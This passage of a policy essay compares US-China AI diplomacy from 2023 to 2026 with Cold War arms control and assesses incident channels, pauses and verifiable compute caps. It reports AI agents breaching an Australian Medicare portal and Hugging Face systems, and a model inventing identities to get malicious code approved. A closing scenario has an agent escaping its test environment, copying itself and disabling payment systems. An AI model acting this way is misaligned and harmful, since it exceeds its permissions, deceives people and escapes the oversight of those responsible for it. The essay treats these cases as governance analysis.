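The Bletchley Declaration was the most politically important of these texts, because the United States and China both signed its warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". But it required so little that a government could have signed it, attended the next summit and changed no policy. It also came eleven months after the shock, compared with five months for the binding conventions that followed Chernobyl.

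Part of the explanation is that when ChatGPT appeared, there was no draft treaty on advanced AI that governments had already discussed, as there had been for the limited test ban in August 1962. The pause letter named a limit, but it gave no way to check compliance and was written without any government's agreement.

In early November 2023 the British and American governments each announced an AI safety institute, a government body that would test advanced models and study their risks. The British one grew out of a task force that Sunak's government had set up that spring. Each government could create its institute without another country's consent, and neither institute had the power to stop a company from releasing a model.

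### Laws already being drafted

The binding rules that people sometimes credit to ChatGPT were under way before it existed.

The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021. The draft sorted uses of AI by risk, so software for hiring staff, for example, would face stricter rules than a spam filter. That approach did not suit a model that people could use for almost anything. EU governments had begun to discuss rules for general-purpose AI before ChatGPT, but its release made the need for such rules much more urgent. In June 2023 the European Parliament added duties for the makers of these models, and negotiators agreed on the final law that December. It came into force in August 2024, with extra obligations for the most powerful models. The EU would have had an AI law without ChatGPT, but the release changed what the law covered.

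The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, had been working on AI since 2019. One committee studied whether a treaty was feasible, and a second began work on the text in 2022. The organisation adopted the resulting convention in May 2024 and opened it for signature that September, when the United States, Britain and the EU signed. China is not a party. The convention requires governments to make sure the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect national security.

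Both cases support the point about preparation. The rules that became law already had drafts or committees in place before November 2022, while the texts that governments started afterwards were voluntary. But neither is an arms control agreement between rivals. The EU legislates for its own market, and the Council of Europe convention leaves out the military uses on which rivals would most want assurances.

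An American measure that did bind companies lasted only fifteen months. On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered the developers of the largest models to tell the government about their safety tests. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. Like the nuclear pledges of 1991, the order rested on one president's decision, so a later president could reverse it without anyone else's agreement.

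### From Bletchley to New Delhi

At the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, companies made the most specific promises of the series. Sixteen developers, including the Chinese firm Zhipu AI, promised to publish the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Each company could choose its own threshold. Ten governments and the EU signed a declaration on safety and innovation, and a larger group signed a ministerial statement, but China signed neither.

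At the Paris summit in February 2025, the French hosts moved the emphasis to investment, jobs and access to AI. About sixty countries, including China, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and Britain refused. The British government complained that the text did too little about national security and global governance. J. D. Vance, the American vice president, told the summit he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety.

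At the fourth summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, more than eighty countries, this time including both the United States and China, endorsed a voluntary and very general declaration. The head of the American delegation said his government rejected global governance of AI altogether. The summits' names reflect the same drift, from the "AI Safety Summit" at Bletchley to the "AI Impact Summit" in New Delhi.

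Some of the technical work outlasted the political interest. The British and American institutes still test models, though in 2025 both governments dropped "safety" from their names, and they are now the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, respectively. The scientific report that governments commissioned at Bletchley now appears regularly as the *International AI Safety Report*. In May 2026 a leading Chinese foreign policy institute cited it when arguing that the risks of general-purpose AI had become a global issue, according to the newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. So the report, though not binding, has given Chinese and Western experts some common ground, which is useful preparation.

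### How the United States and China began to talk

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in May 2024. That November Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The two governments did not formally discuss AI risks again for two years.

The United States and China agreed to resume their AI dialogue when Trump visited Beijing on 13–15 May 2026, but they described the outcome differently. Beijing announced the dialogue as a formal result of the summit, while Washington at first issued no matching statement, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. The American account came from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who spoke in television interviews of a protocol to keep the most powerful models away from "non-state bad actors" (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing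 AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* reports that on 19 May the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed only that there would be an "intergovernmental dialogue".

Bessent thought the talks might start within four to eight weeks, but in July AsiaOne's *US, China to hold AI talks in September, sources say* (2026) reported that they were set for September, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington.

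On Sunday 20 September Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York and proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affected national security. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Bessent left US controls on AI chip exports out of the discussion, and that Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal. Xi arrived three days later. Late on Friday 25 September the White House announced that the two governments had agreed to a dialogue and a channel for incidents.

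The governments went from a formal proposal to an announcement in five days, faster than anything in 1963. The speed is less impressive because they agreed only that a channel should exist. Leaving out chips also helped, much as postponing the question of Germany had helped the negotiators in Moscow in 1963.

### Two announcements of one agreement

The U.S. and Chinese governments did not publish a joint text, but the key sentences from each side, printed in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are similar enough to suggest that officials had agreed on the wording. Both describe a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents.

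The most obvious difference between the White House and Chinese versions is the name of the technology. The White House version uses "super intelligence", or SI, throughout, which is the term Trump prefers. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House also said the two sides had agreed to use it. The Chinese version uses "AI", as does *Urgent* (2026), a short notice from the state news agency Xinhua, so if there was an agreement on terminology, China did not follow it immediately.

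The difference in wording could matter later, but probably not much, because the Trump administration uses "superintelligence" (SI) as a synonym for AI and the two governments most likely mean the same technology. Outside the White House, "superintelligence" usually means a system far more capable than people. A channel limited to such systems might cover nothing that exists today, whereas a channel for "AI" could cover a faulty chatbot.

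The White House also said the countries had "established" the dialogue and would hold the next exchange "by November 2026". According to the Chinese text, they had agreed "on the establishment" of a dialogue and would meet "in November". These look like differences of drafting or translation.

The American and Chinese governments want different things. In September Bessent described the aim as moving "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers. The Chinese account of the leaders' meeting stressed preventing misuse and keeping AI under human control. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) says that China sees AI as a threat to the security of its ruling party as well as to international security. Chinese officials may therefore want to treat as incidents some events that the Americans would regard as free speech.

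### The incident channel beside the 1963 memorandum

American commentators compared the channel with the Cold War "red telephone". The 1963 hotline memorandum was also short, but its annex specified what engineers were to build.

| Point | Moscow–Washington hotline, June 1963 | US–China AI incident channel, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Form | One text, signed by both governments and binding | Separate announcements |
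| When to use it | In an emergency, with no further definition | For AI incidents; Bessent later said "serious" ones |
| Who talks | The two heads of government | Not stated |
| Who operates it | Each government runs the part on its own territory | Not stated |
| Speed | Open at all times, with prompt delivery to the leader | "Prompt" notices, with no time limit |
| Equipment and codes | Specified in the annex | Not stated |
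| Language | Each side writes in its own | Not stated |
| Cost | Divided between the two governments | Not stated |
| Start | First test message ten weeks after signature | No date given |

The 2026 column relies partly on remarks by Bessent that the Treasury released on 11 November. He said the channel would carry prompt notices of serious incidents involving either country's models, but did not say when it would start or how alerts would be handled, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). He also said the governments planned to exchange methods for evaluating models and testing them before release. Berkowitz had pointed out in September that nobody had said which incidents would be serious enough to report or what each side would have to tell the other.

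The 25 September announcement is more comparable to the Soviet Union's acceptance of a hotline in principle on 5 April 1963 than to the finished hotline memorandum. The two sides signed that memorandum 76 days after the Soviet acceptance. The AI channel will be slower than the hotline only if its details are still unsigned after 10 December 2026.

The lack of a definition of an incident is a bigger problem for the AI channel than it was for the hotline. Kennedy and Khrushchev could use their line for whatever they thought urgent, so nobody had to decide in advance what counted as an incident. Bessent has described something closer to a duty to warn, and if that duty is vague, a government can easily avoid it by deciding that an event was not serious. Governments can avoid the duty in the Chernobyl convention on early warning in the same way.

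Another difficulty is that private companies run most of the leading AI models, whereas in 1963 the two governments owned the missiles they might have to explain. A government can pass on a warning only if the company tells it what has happened. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent (an AI program that carries out tasks on its own) broke into an Australian government portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the Australian government did not hear about it until September. If an ally waited about three months to learn of an incident on its own systems, a rival might wait longer.

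Besides the new AI channel, China and the US promised to speed up work on crisis communications between their armed forces, and China's foreign ministry said they would sign a memorandum on it, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). China could refuse to use the AI channel when relations are bad, as it has with military contacts.

Lonergan classes the channel and the dialogue as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals less secretive and less likely to blunder into a conflict. She argues that they are not arms control, because they restrain neither country's AI and include no verification or enforcement. The hotline was also a confidence-building measure, but the United States and China have no agreement like the test ban that followed it.

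### What happened in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at a summit of Asian and Pacific economies in Shenzhen. Their public positions had not changed since September, when Xi called for AI to stay under human control and Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). In Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, Euronews reported in *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The dispute over AI chips was still unresolved (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). The US Commerce Department had tightened its restrictions three days before the meeting.

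The main news about AI came the next day from Bessent, in an interview with the television channel CNBC. He said the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved when armed forces use AI. But he described the agreement in three different ways, which AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes:

- humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes"
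- SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions"
- no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved

The first version would cover even a single drone choosing a target. The last would change very little, because people already order major operations, and a commander could still launch an attack and let machines pick the targets. Neither version defines "involved". A person who approves each strike is involved, but someone who watches a screen and could in theory intervene may be too.

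No written statement released after the talks contained the agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reported that more than a week later neither government had explained how it would work. The 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons was narrower but firmer, since the White House published its wording the same day. In May, Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, had suggested that the two countries add more detailed rules to that text and extend it to other nuclear powers. The Shenzhen understanding covers many more weapons, but so far it has none of the detail Sun wanted.

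It is also unclear whether the leaders' conversation was the exchange on AI that both governments had promised for November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. Their next chance to agree on more is in mid-December, when Trump and Xi are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami.

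### Did the incidents of 2026 prompt these steps?

Several events that year could count as shocks. In the spring Anthropic gave a limited group access to Mythos, a model that exposed serious flaws in widely used software, which banks and other companies rushed to repair. The Medicare breach followed in June. News emerged in August that another Anthropic model had invented identities and contacted real people to persuade them to approve malicious code. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, then resigned and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". After that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX called for stricter regulation of the most advanced AI.

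These events had little influence on the dates of the meetings. The summits in Shenzhen and Miami were regular international gatherings, and Trump and Xi had discussed exchanging visits when they met in South Korea in October 2025. No incident led them to call an emergency meeting. The clearest sign is that, after May, officials waited four months, until Xi's visit gave them a deadline. If alarm about Mythos had determined the timing, they would have had good reason to keep to Bessent's timetable of four to eight weeks.

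Mythos may still have helped to put AI on the agenda in Beijing. A week before the summit, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argued in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* that concern over the model made this the time for a dialogue. Bessent's emphasis on keeping powerful models from criminals and other private groups also fits the fear that such groups would use a model like Mythos to break into computers. But some Chinese experts already wanted talks before Mythos appeared. In January, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for the official dialogue to resume, and in February, Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic risks.

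The incident channel is more plausibly a response to the year's events. Bessent proposed it in September, when the agents' misbehaviour was in the news, and it deals with that kind of problem. But in May two Chinese scholars, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University and Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, had already each recommended a way for the two countries to report AI incidents to each other. Xiao worried that one side might mistake a malfunctioning system for a deliberate attack. Schelling had made much the same argument in 1960 for a direct line.

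Neither leader sounded frightened by the incidents. Shortly before the September summit, Trump dismissed fears that AI could threaten human survival as a "sick conspiracy" to help China win. The Chinese leadership and state-backed media accused Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, of fearmongering to help America win. Both sides later softened their language, but nothing suggests that the two leaders shared the kind of fear Kennedy and Khrushchev felt after the Cuban missile crisis.

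AI-assisted cyberattacks are even less likely to have produced the channel, because much of the increase came later. On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attacks could have given the two leaders a reason to go further in Shenzhen, but Bessent said that "dangerous" Chinese models were being used in cyberattacks and that America's best defence was to stay ahead.

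The summits explain when the two governments acted, and the incidents may explain why they chose a channel for warnings over some other modest announcement. If a shock had really changed either government's mind, they would probably have departed from the summit schedule, or at least made a concession on chips.

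## Could an AI shock produce a binding limit within weeks?

The incidents of 2026 may have encouraged the United States and China to promise to warn each other, but neither government accepted a limit on the AI it could build. A more harmful incident might change that. Writers on AI risk disagree about how likely this is, and some of the strongest supporters of a limit are also the least willing to wait for a shock.

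### Why a shock might work

Governments have sometimes acted quickly on problems they had neglected for years, as they did with the test ban in 1963, the Chernobyl conventions in 1986 and the nuclear withdrawals of 1991.

Advanced AI also involves fewer governments and companies than most global problems. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) expect that if the United States and China agreed on a halt, the two countries could bring in nearly all others. Scher and his co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence.

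A pause would be quick to carry out. The United States needed much of the 1990s to dismantle the warheads Bush gave up, but a company can stop training a model the day it decides to. Some company heads already support common rules. At the UN Security Council in September 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, called for shared testing standards, according to *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026). In 1963, by contrast, the weapons scientist Edward Teller campaigned against the test ban.

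The shock might not have to involve the danger that worries people most. *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for a halt, notes that the United States responded to the attacks of 11 September 2001 partly by overthrowing the government of Iraq, which was largely unrelated to them. Some American officials already wanted to do that, and the attacks gave them an excuse. In the same way, politicians who already wanted a ban on superintelligence might get one after a smaller AI disaster.

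### Why it might not

That website mostly argues the opposite. An AI capable of defeating humanity would be unlikely to make a clumsy attempt first, so any survivable disaster would probably come from a much weaker one. If a terrorist used a chatbot to design a virus, AI companies could say they needed to build better models quickly to defend against the next one. After COVID-19, governments did not ban research that makes viruses more dangerous, even though scientists could not rule out that a laboratory accident had caused the pandemic.

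People may also get used to small incidents. In the summer of 2026 AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during an OpenAI test, and that September a UN-backed scientific panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling". The break-in led to declarations, though ten years earlier it might have seemed like an obvious reason to stop.

David Abecassis, one of the MIRI researchers who wrote the draft agreement, lists eight conditions for a successful warning shot. It must happen, and early enough to prevent something worse. It must be vivid, sudden and surprising. People must blame AI for it and respond by wanting less AI development, and a workable policy must be ready.

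He then applies this test to several possible events. An AI-assisted pandemic would be vivid and sudden, but investigators might never prove that AI had helped, and governments would want AI to develop vaccines. Military uses of AI tend to arrive gradually and in secret, and they usually make other armed forces want them too. An attack on power or water supplies is more likely, and investigators could more easily link it to AI. But people have expected such attacks for years, and companies would sell AI as the defence. Abecassis concludes that there may be no warning shot that leads to an adequate response, so governments should act now.

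Others have compared past disasters and found that those that led to treaties had an institution that could bring governments together, a clear cause, harm across borders, compatible interests and a ready solution. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, had all of these. DuPont, a leading manufacturer of the chemicals, had also developed profitable substitutes and no longer opposed a ban, whereas AI companies have no obvious substitute for more capable models.

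Abecassis sets a demanding test because he wants a complete halt. The Cuban missile crisis did not turn either superpower against nuclear weapons, yet a hotline and a test ban followed. Governments could likewise agree to warn one another about AI accidents without believing that AI could kill everyone. Sceptics may be hard to persuade of that danger. A project involving Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, asked people sceptical of AI risk what would change their minds. They put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 0.1 percent, and said they would raise it only to 0.25 percent if AI incidents killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion of damage.

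### Is there a text ready?

Several groups have drafted treaties or plans. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* introduces a draft by a researcher and the campaigner Andrea Miotti that would ban AI systems trained with more than a set amount of computing. The proposal in *new ai safety treaty paper out* is less strict. Developers could go above the threshold under close supervision, and a network of government AI safety institutes could order a pause if the risks were unacceptable.

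MIRI published the most detailed of these drafts in November 2025. The full report is more than fifty pages long, and its agreement has fifteen articles, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026). The agreement would ban AI training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations in total, and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. A council, initially just the United States and China, would govern it. The drafters admit that it would mean giving up useful technology and hurting industry, and that the political will for it does not yet exist.

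Members of both houses of Congress have asked for concrete proposals, according to If Anyone Builds It's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. But no government appears to have formally proposed any of these texts to another. Singapore came closest when its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the UN General Assembly on 26 September 2026 that governments should consider a framework convention on AI safeguards, as Garekar (2026) reports in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*. Such a convention sets out principles and creates institutions, but leaves most detailed limits for later. Balakrishnan also said it was too late to call for a halt.

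By August 1962, the limited test ban was a four-page draft that two governments had formally offered to a third. MIRI's draft is closer to the long comprehensive treaties that failed, because it needs chip inventories, inspectors and a new organisation. The draft would still save time if leaders suddenly wanted a cap, but they would have to negotiate almost from the beginning.

Governments have done more work on reporting AI incidents. In September the leaders of twenty countries and the European Commission called for shared reporting of serious incidents, according to the President of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They also asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could convene governments when AI reached certain levels of capability. Such an institution could convene them without a disaster, because governments would have agreed beforehand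 which test results should trigger a meeting.

On 9 November nine governments and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed a more detailed text, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). They supported rapid alerts and a common way to classify incidents, but promised only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Neither the United States nor China signed either text, and Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers did not sign the Paris one.

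### What could each side check from outside?

Unlike an atmospheric nuclear test, training an AI model leaves no debris for other countries to collect. But it does require specialised chips, data centres and a lot of electricity, so most proposals for checking a limit start with those.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers three tasks for inspectors: finding the computers, confirming that a known group of them was not carrying out a large training run, and confirming that safety test results were genuine. A government's own satellites and intelligence agencies could mainly help find the computers, by photographing data centres, their cooling equipment and their power lines, and by tracking shipments of chips.

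How easy a data centre is to find depends on its size, and therefore on where governments set the limit. A rough calculation shows how much the limit matters. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second. Suppose training uses half of this capacity and lasts 90 days, and each chip needs 1.5 kilowatts, including power for cooling and other equipment.

| Size of training run | H100 chips needed for 90 days | Electricity needed |
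|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations | About 26,000 | 39 megawatts |
| 10^25 operations | About 2,600 | 3.9 megawatts |
| 10^24 operations | About 260 | 0.4 megawatts |
| 10^22 operations | 3 | A few kilowatts |

A new 39-megawatt data centre would be hard to hide from a government looking for it. But an ordinary commercial building could hold 260 chips, and a developer using newer, faster chips would need fewer. MIRI's draft therefore bans groups of more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside monitored buildings. On the same assumptions, 16 H100s would take about four years to perform 10^24 operations.

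A limit of 10^26 operations would be the easiest to check, and President Biden's 2023 order used that figure as its reporting threshold. But it would have missed some models close to the best of 2025. Scher and colleagues put the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, at about 4 × 10^24 operations and that of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24. Developers publish too little data, so they had confident estimates for only some models. Another government therefore could not rely on public figures to judge the size of a training run.

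Finding a data centre also does not show what its chips are doing, because the same chips can train a new model or run an old one for customers. MIRI proposes giving inspectors continuous physical access until engineers have developed tamper-resistant monitoring devices for the chips. In the test-ban talks, Khrushchev ended up refusing even three inspections a year. A cap on training therefore fails the condition that most distinguished the Partial Test Ban Treaty from the comprehensive ban, which is that compliance can be checked without on-site inspections.

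Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, see a more basic problem. Nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that other experts can repeat, such as the neutron readings they used to tell a banned Soviet missile from a similar one that was allowed. No comparable measurement can show beforehand whether an AI system will cause harm. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, think it may be too early for AI arms control and suggest confidence-building measures in the meantime. Their objection applies less to a cap on the computing used for training, since inspectors can count chips without understanding the model, but the amount of computing is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is.

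That guide gets less accurate every year. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls about sixfold each year. If this continued, in about two and a half years a run of 10^24 operations could produce what now takes 10^26. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) likewise argues against relying on computing limits alone, because better data and algorithms would keep improving AI. MIRI would restrict some kinds of research and check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers, which would be far more intrusive than counting chips.

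A cap on new training would not remove models that people have already downloaded, such as DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B. *The Closing Window* (2026) finds that if catastrophically dangerous systems already existed, governments would also have to monitor how people used them, including on small groups of chips. A limit agreed after the shock may therefore be much harder to enforce than one agreed before it.

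Even a pause that both sides honoured could become less stable. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause based on Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Under Plan A, governments would declare their computers, inspectors would count the chips and developers would train models only in audited data centres. But companies would keep buying computers, so the longer the pause lasted, the sooner a country that cheated could catch up with the leader, and the less time the other country would have to respond. In the model, the catch-up time falls from 12 months to 5.74 months after two years. It becomes too short to support a voluntary agreement after about 19 months, although Plan A's pause is meant to last five years. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, and cheaper monitoring and faster responses would make the pause last longer.

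### Who would have to agree?

The United States and China could make a first agreement on their own. In 2025 MIRI's researchers estimated that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They thought a pause by those two countries alone might last a couple of years before another developer caught up. Two governments would therefore be enough at first, as in 1991, but a lasting cap would need many more.

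The United Nations would be a slow place to start. In November 2026 a UN committee approved a draft resolution on AI governance by only 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote*. The United States and the European Union had objected. Two days earlier Secretary-General António Guterres had asked governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). AI has no equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which in 1986 had a legal staff, experts and both powers as members.

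It is less clear that the two leaders could deliver what they promised. Bush commanded the forces that owned the artillery shells. Private companies own most of the leading American models and the data centres that train them, and Congress has not passed a law written to let a president stop a training run. A bill unveiled in September would go further, permanently banning superintelligence and creating a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). In an emergency, a president would probably ask the companies to stop and would look for older legal powers to use against any that refused. Some would agree, at least for a while. Others might go to court or wait to see what their competitors did.

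The Chinese government has more control over its companies and could probably stop them faster, but outsiders would find it harder to tell whether it had done so.

A formal treaty would also need 67 votes in the Senate if every senator voted. An agreement to exchange warnings could take effect on signature, as the hotline memorandum did. Matched pauses would not need any agreement.

### Would both governments want it?

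In 1963 and 1991, both sides had reasons besides the shock to want the agreement. The United States and China have such reasons today to want a warning system. American officials want more transparency, Chinese scholars have suggested incident reports, and a government that explained an accident quickly could avoid retaliation for an attack it had not ordered.

Neither government has shown a similar interest in slowing down. Trump told the UN in September that he rejected any international scheme to govern AI. In New York that week, Balakrishnan said that China had missed the industrial revolution, suffered for more than a century as a result, and had "absolutely no intention of missing it again". Under the quick agreements of the past, governments mostly gave up weapons they could do without, whereas a cap on training would limit a technology that both countries see as essential to their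 economies and armed forces.

A shock could change this if it convinced both leaders that they might lose control of their own systems. A rival's pause would then also protect them, and they would have less reason to see their own pause as a concession. An incident that harmed only one country, or that looked like misuse by criminals, would be less likely to have this effect.

### A hypothetical incident

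Suppose a new agent breaks out of an American company's test environment and copies itself onto rented servers in several countries. While looking for more computing power, it disables payment systems in the United States and China, and shops in both countries cannot take cards for four days. An agreement would be more likely after this than after most incidents, because both countries suffer and the company has records that show the cause.

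In the first hours, the company knows the agent has escaped but not how far it has spread. If the company signed the Paris declaration, it has promised to be able to shut down models within its control, but the escaped copies are outside its control. Chinese engineers trace the attack to servers rented from an American address, and some of their superiors suspect the US government. Washington can help most by telling Beijing what has happened before Beijing reaches its own conclusion.

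If this happened in December 2026, officials might have no working channel for the message. EconoTimes reported that the planned channel still had no start date in November. Without it, they would have to use embassies, a call between the presidents or the military lines that China has sometimes left unanswered. The title of Kelly, Mishra and Murphy's *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (2026) describes this problem.

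During the first week, engineers restore the payment systems and delete the copies of the agent they can find. Beijing asks for the company's records. These would support the American explanation but also show how the agent works and how it got out, so the company and the intelligence agencies object. If Washington refuses to share anything, Chinese officials have less reason to believe the incident was an accident.

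By about day 10, the American president has asked the leading companies to stop training more capable models for 60 days, and most have agreed. The president announces the pause and invites China to do the same. Gorbachev answered a similar offer in eight days, but he had his own reasons to collect Soviet warheads. Chinese leaders would notice that if both sides stopped, American models would stay ahead. They might ask Washington to ease its controls on chip exports in return. They could also announce a pause and let some work continue, since outsiders couldn't tell whether a data centre was training a model or running one.

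Meanwhile diplomats from both countries start negotiating rules for incident reports. The Chernobyl experts needed only 26 days because they had guidelines to build on. These diplomats have the Paris declaration, the Chernobyl convention and whatever their governments have drafted for the new channel. They could require a report within 24 hours whenever a model copied itself outside its developer's control or broke into computers in the other country. Listing specific incidents would leave a government less room to decide that one was not serious.

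By day 60 the two governments could have signed a short memorandum containing this duty. American law might still not require companies to report every such incident to the government, so at first Washington could pass on only what it knew. The pauses would be about to end, and with no new incident and no way to check on each other, both governments would be under pressure from their companies to let them lapse.

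A verified cap would take much longer. Negotiators might have agreed to discuss one and exchanged lists of their largest data centres. They would still have to choose a threshold, find the remaining chips and decide where inspectors could go. Congress would have to give the government power over the companies, and the Senate might have to approve a treaty. Any one of these steps could take more than 60 days.

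| | Duty to report incidents | Matched pauses | Verified cap on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text or plan | Partly ready | Simple to announce, but no official plan | Private drafts only |
| Who must agree at first | Two governments | Two governments and their leading companies | Two governments, then most others |
| Checking | Little at first; serious incidents may come to light anyway | Large sites from outside, but not what the chips are doing | Inspectors and chip inventories |
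| Approval | Signature, then rules for companies | Company consent or emergency powers | New laws and probably a Senate vote |
| Do both governments want it now? | Yes, in general terms | No | No |
| Chance of being in place by day 60 | Good | Possible if both leaders are frightened | Very low |

Even the reporting duty would be doubtful if a few details changed. If the agent had erased the company's records or damaged only Chinese systems, Beijing might have treated the incident as an attack and retaliated before anyone began drafting an agreement.
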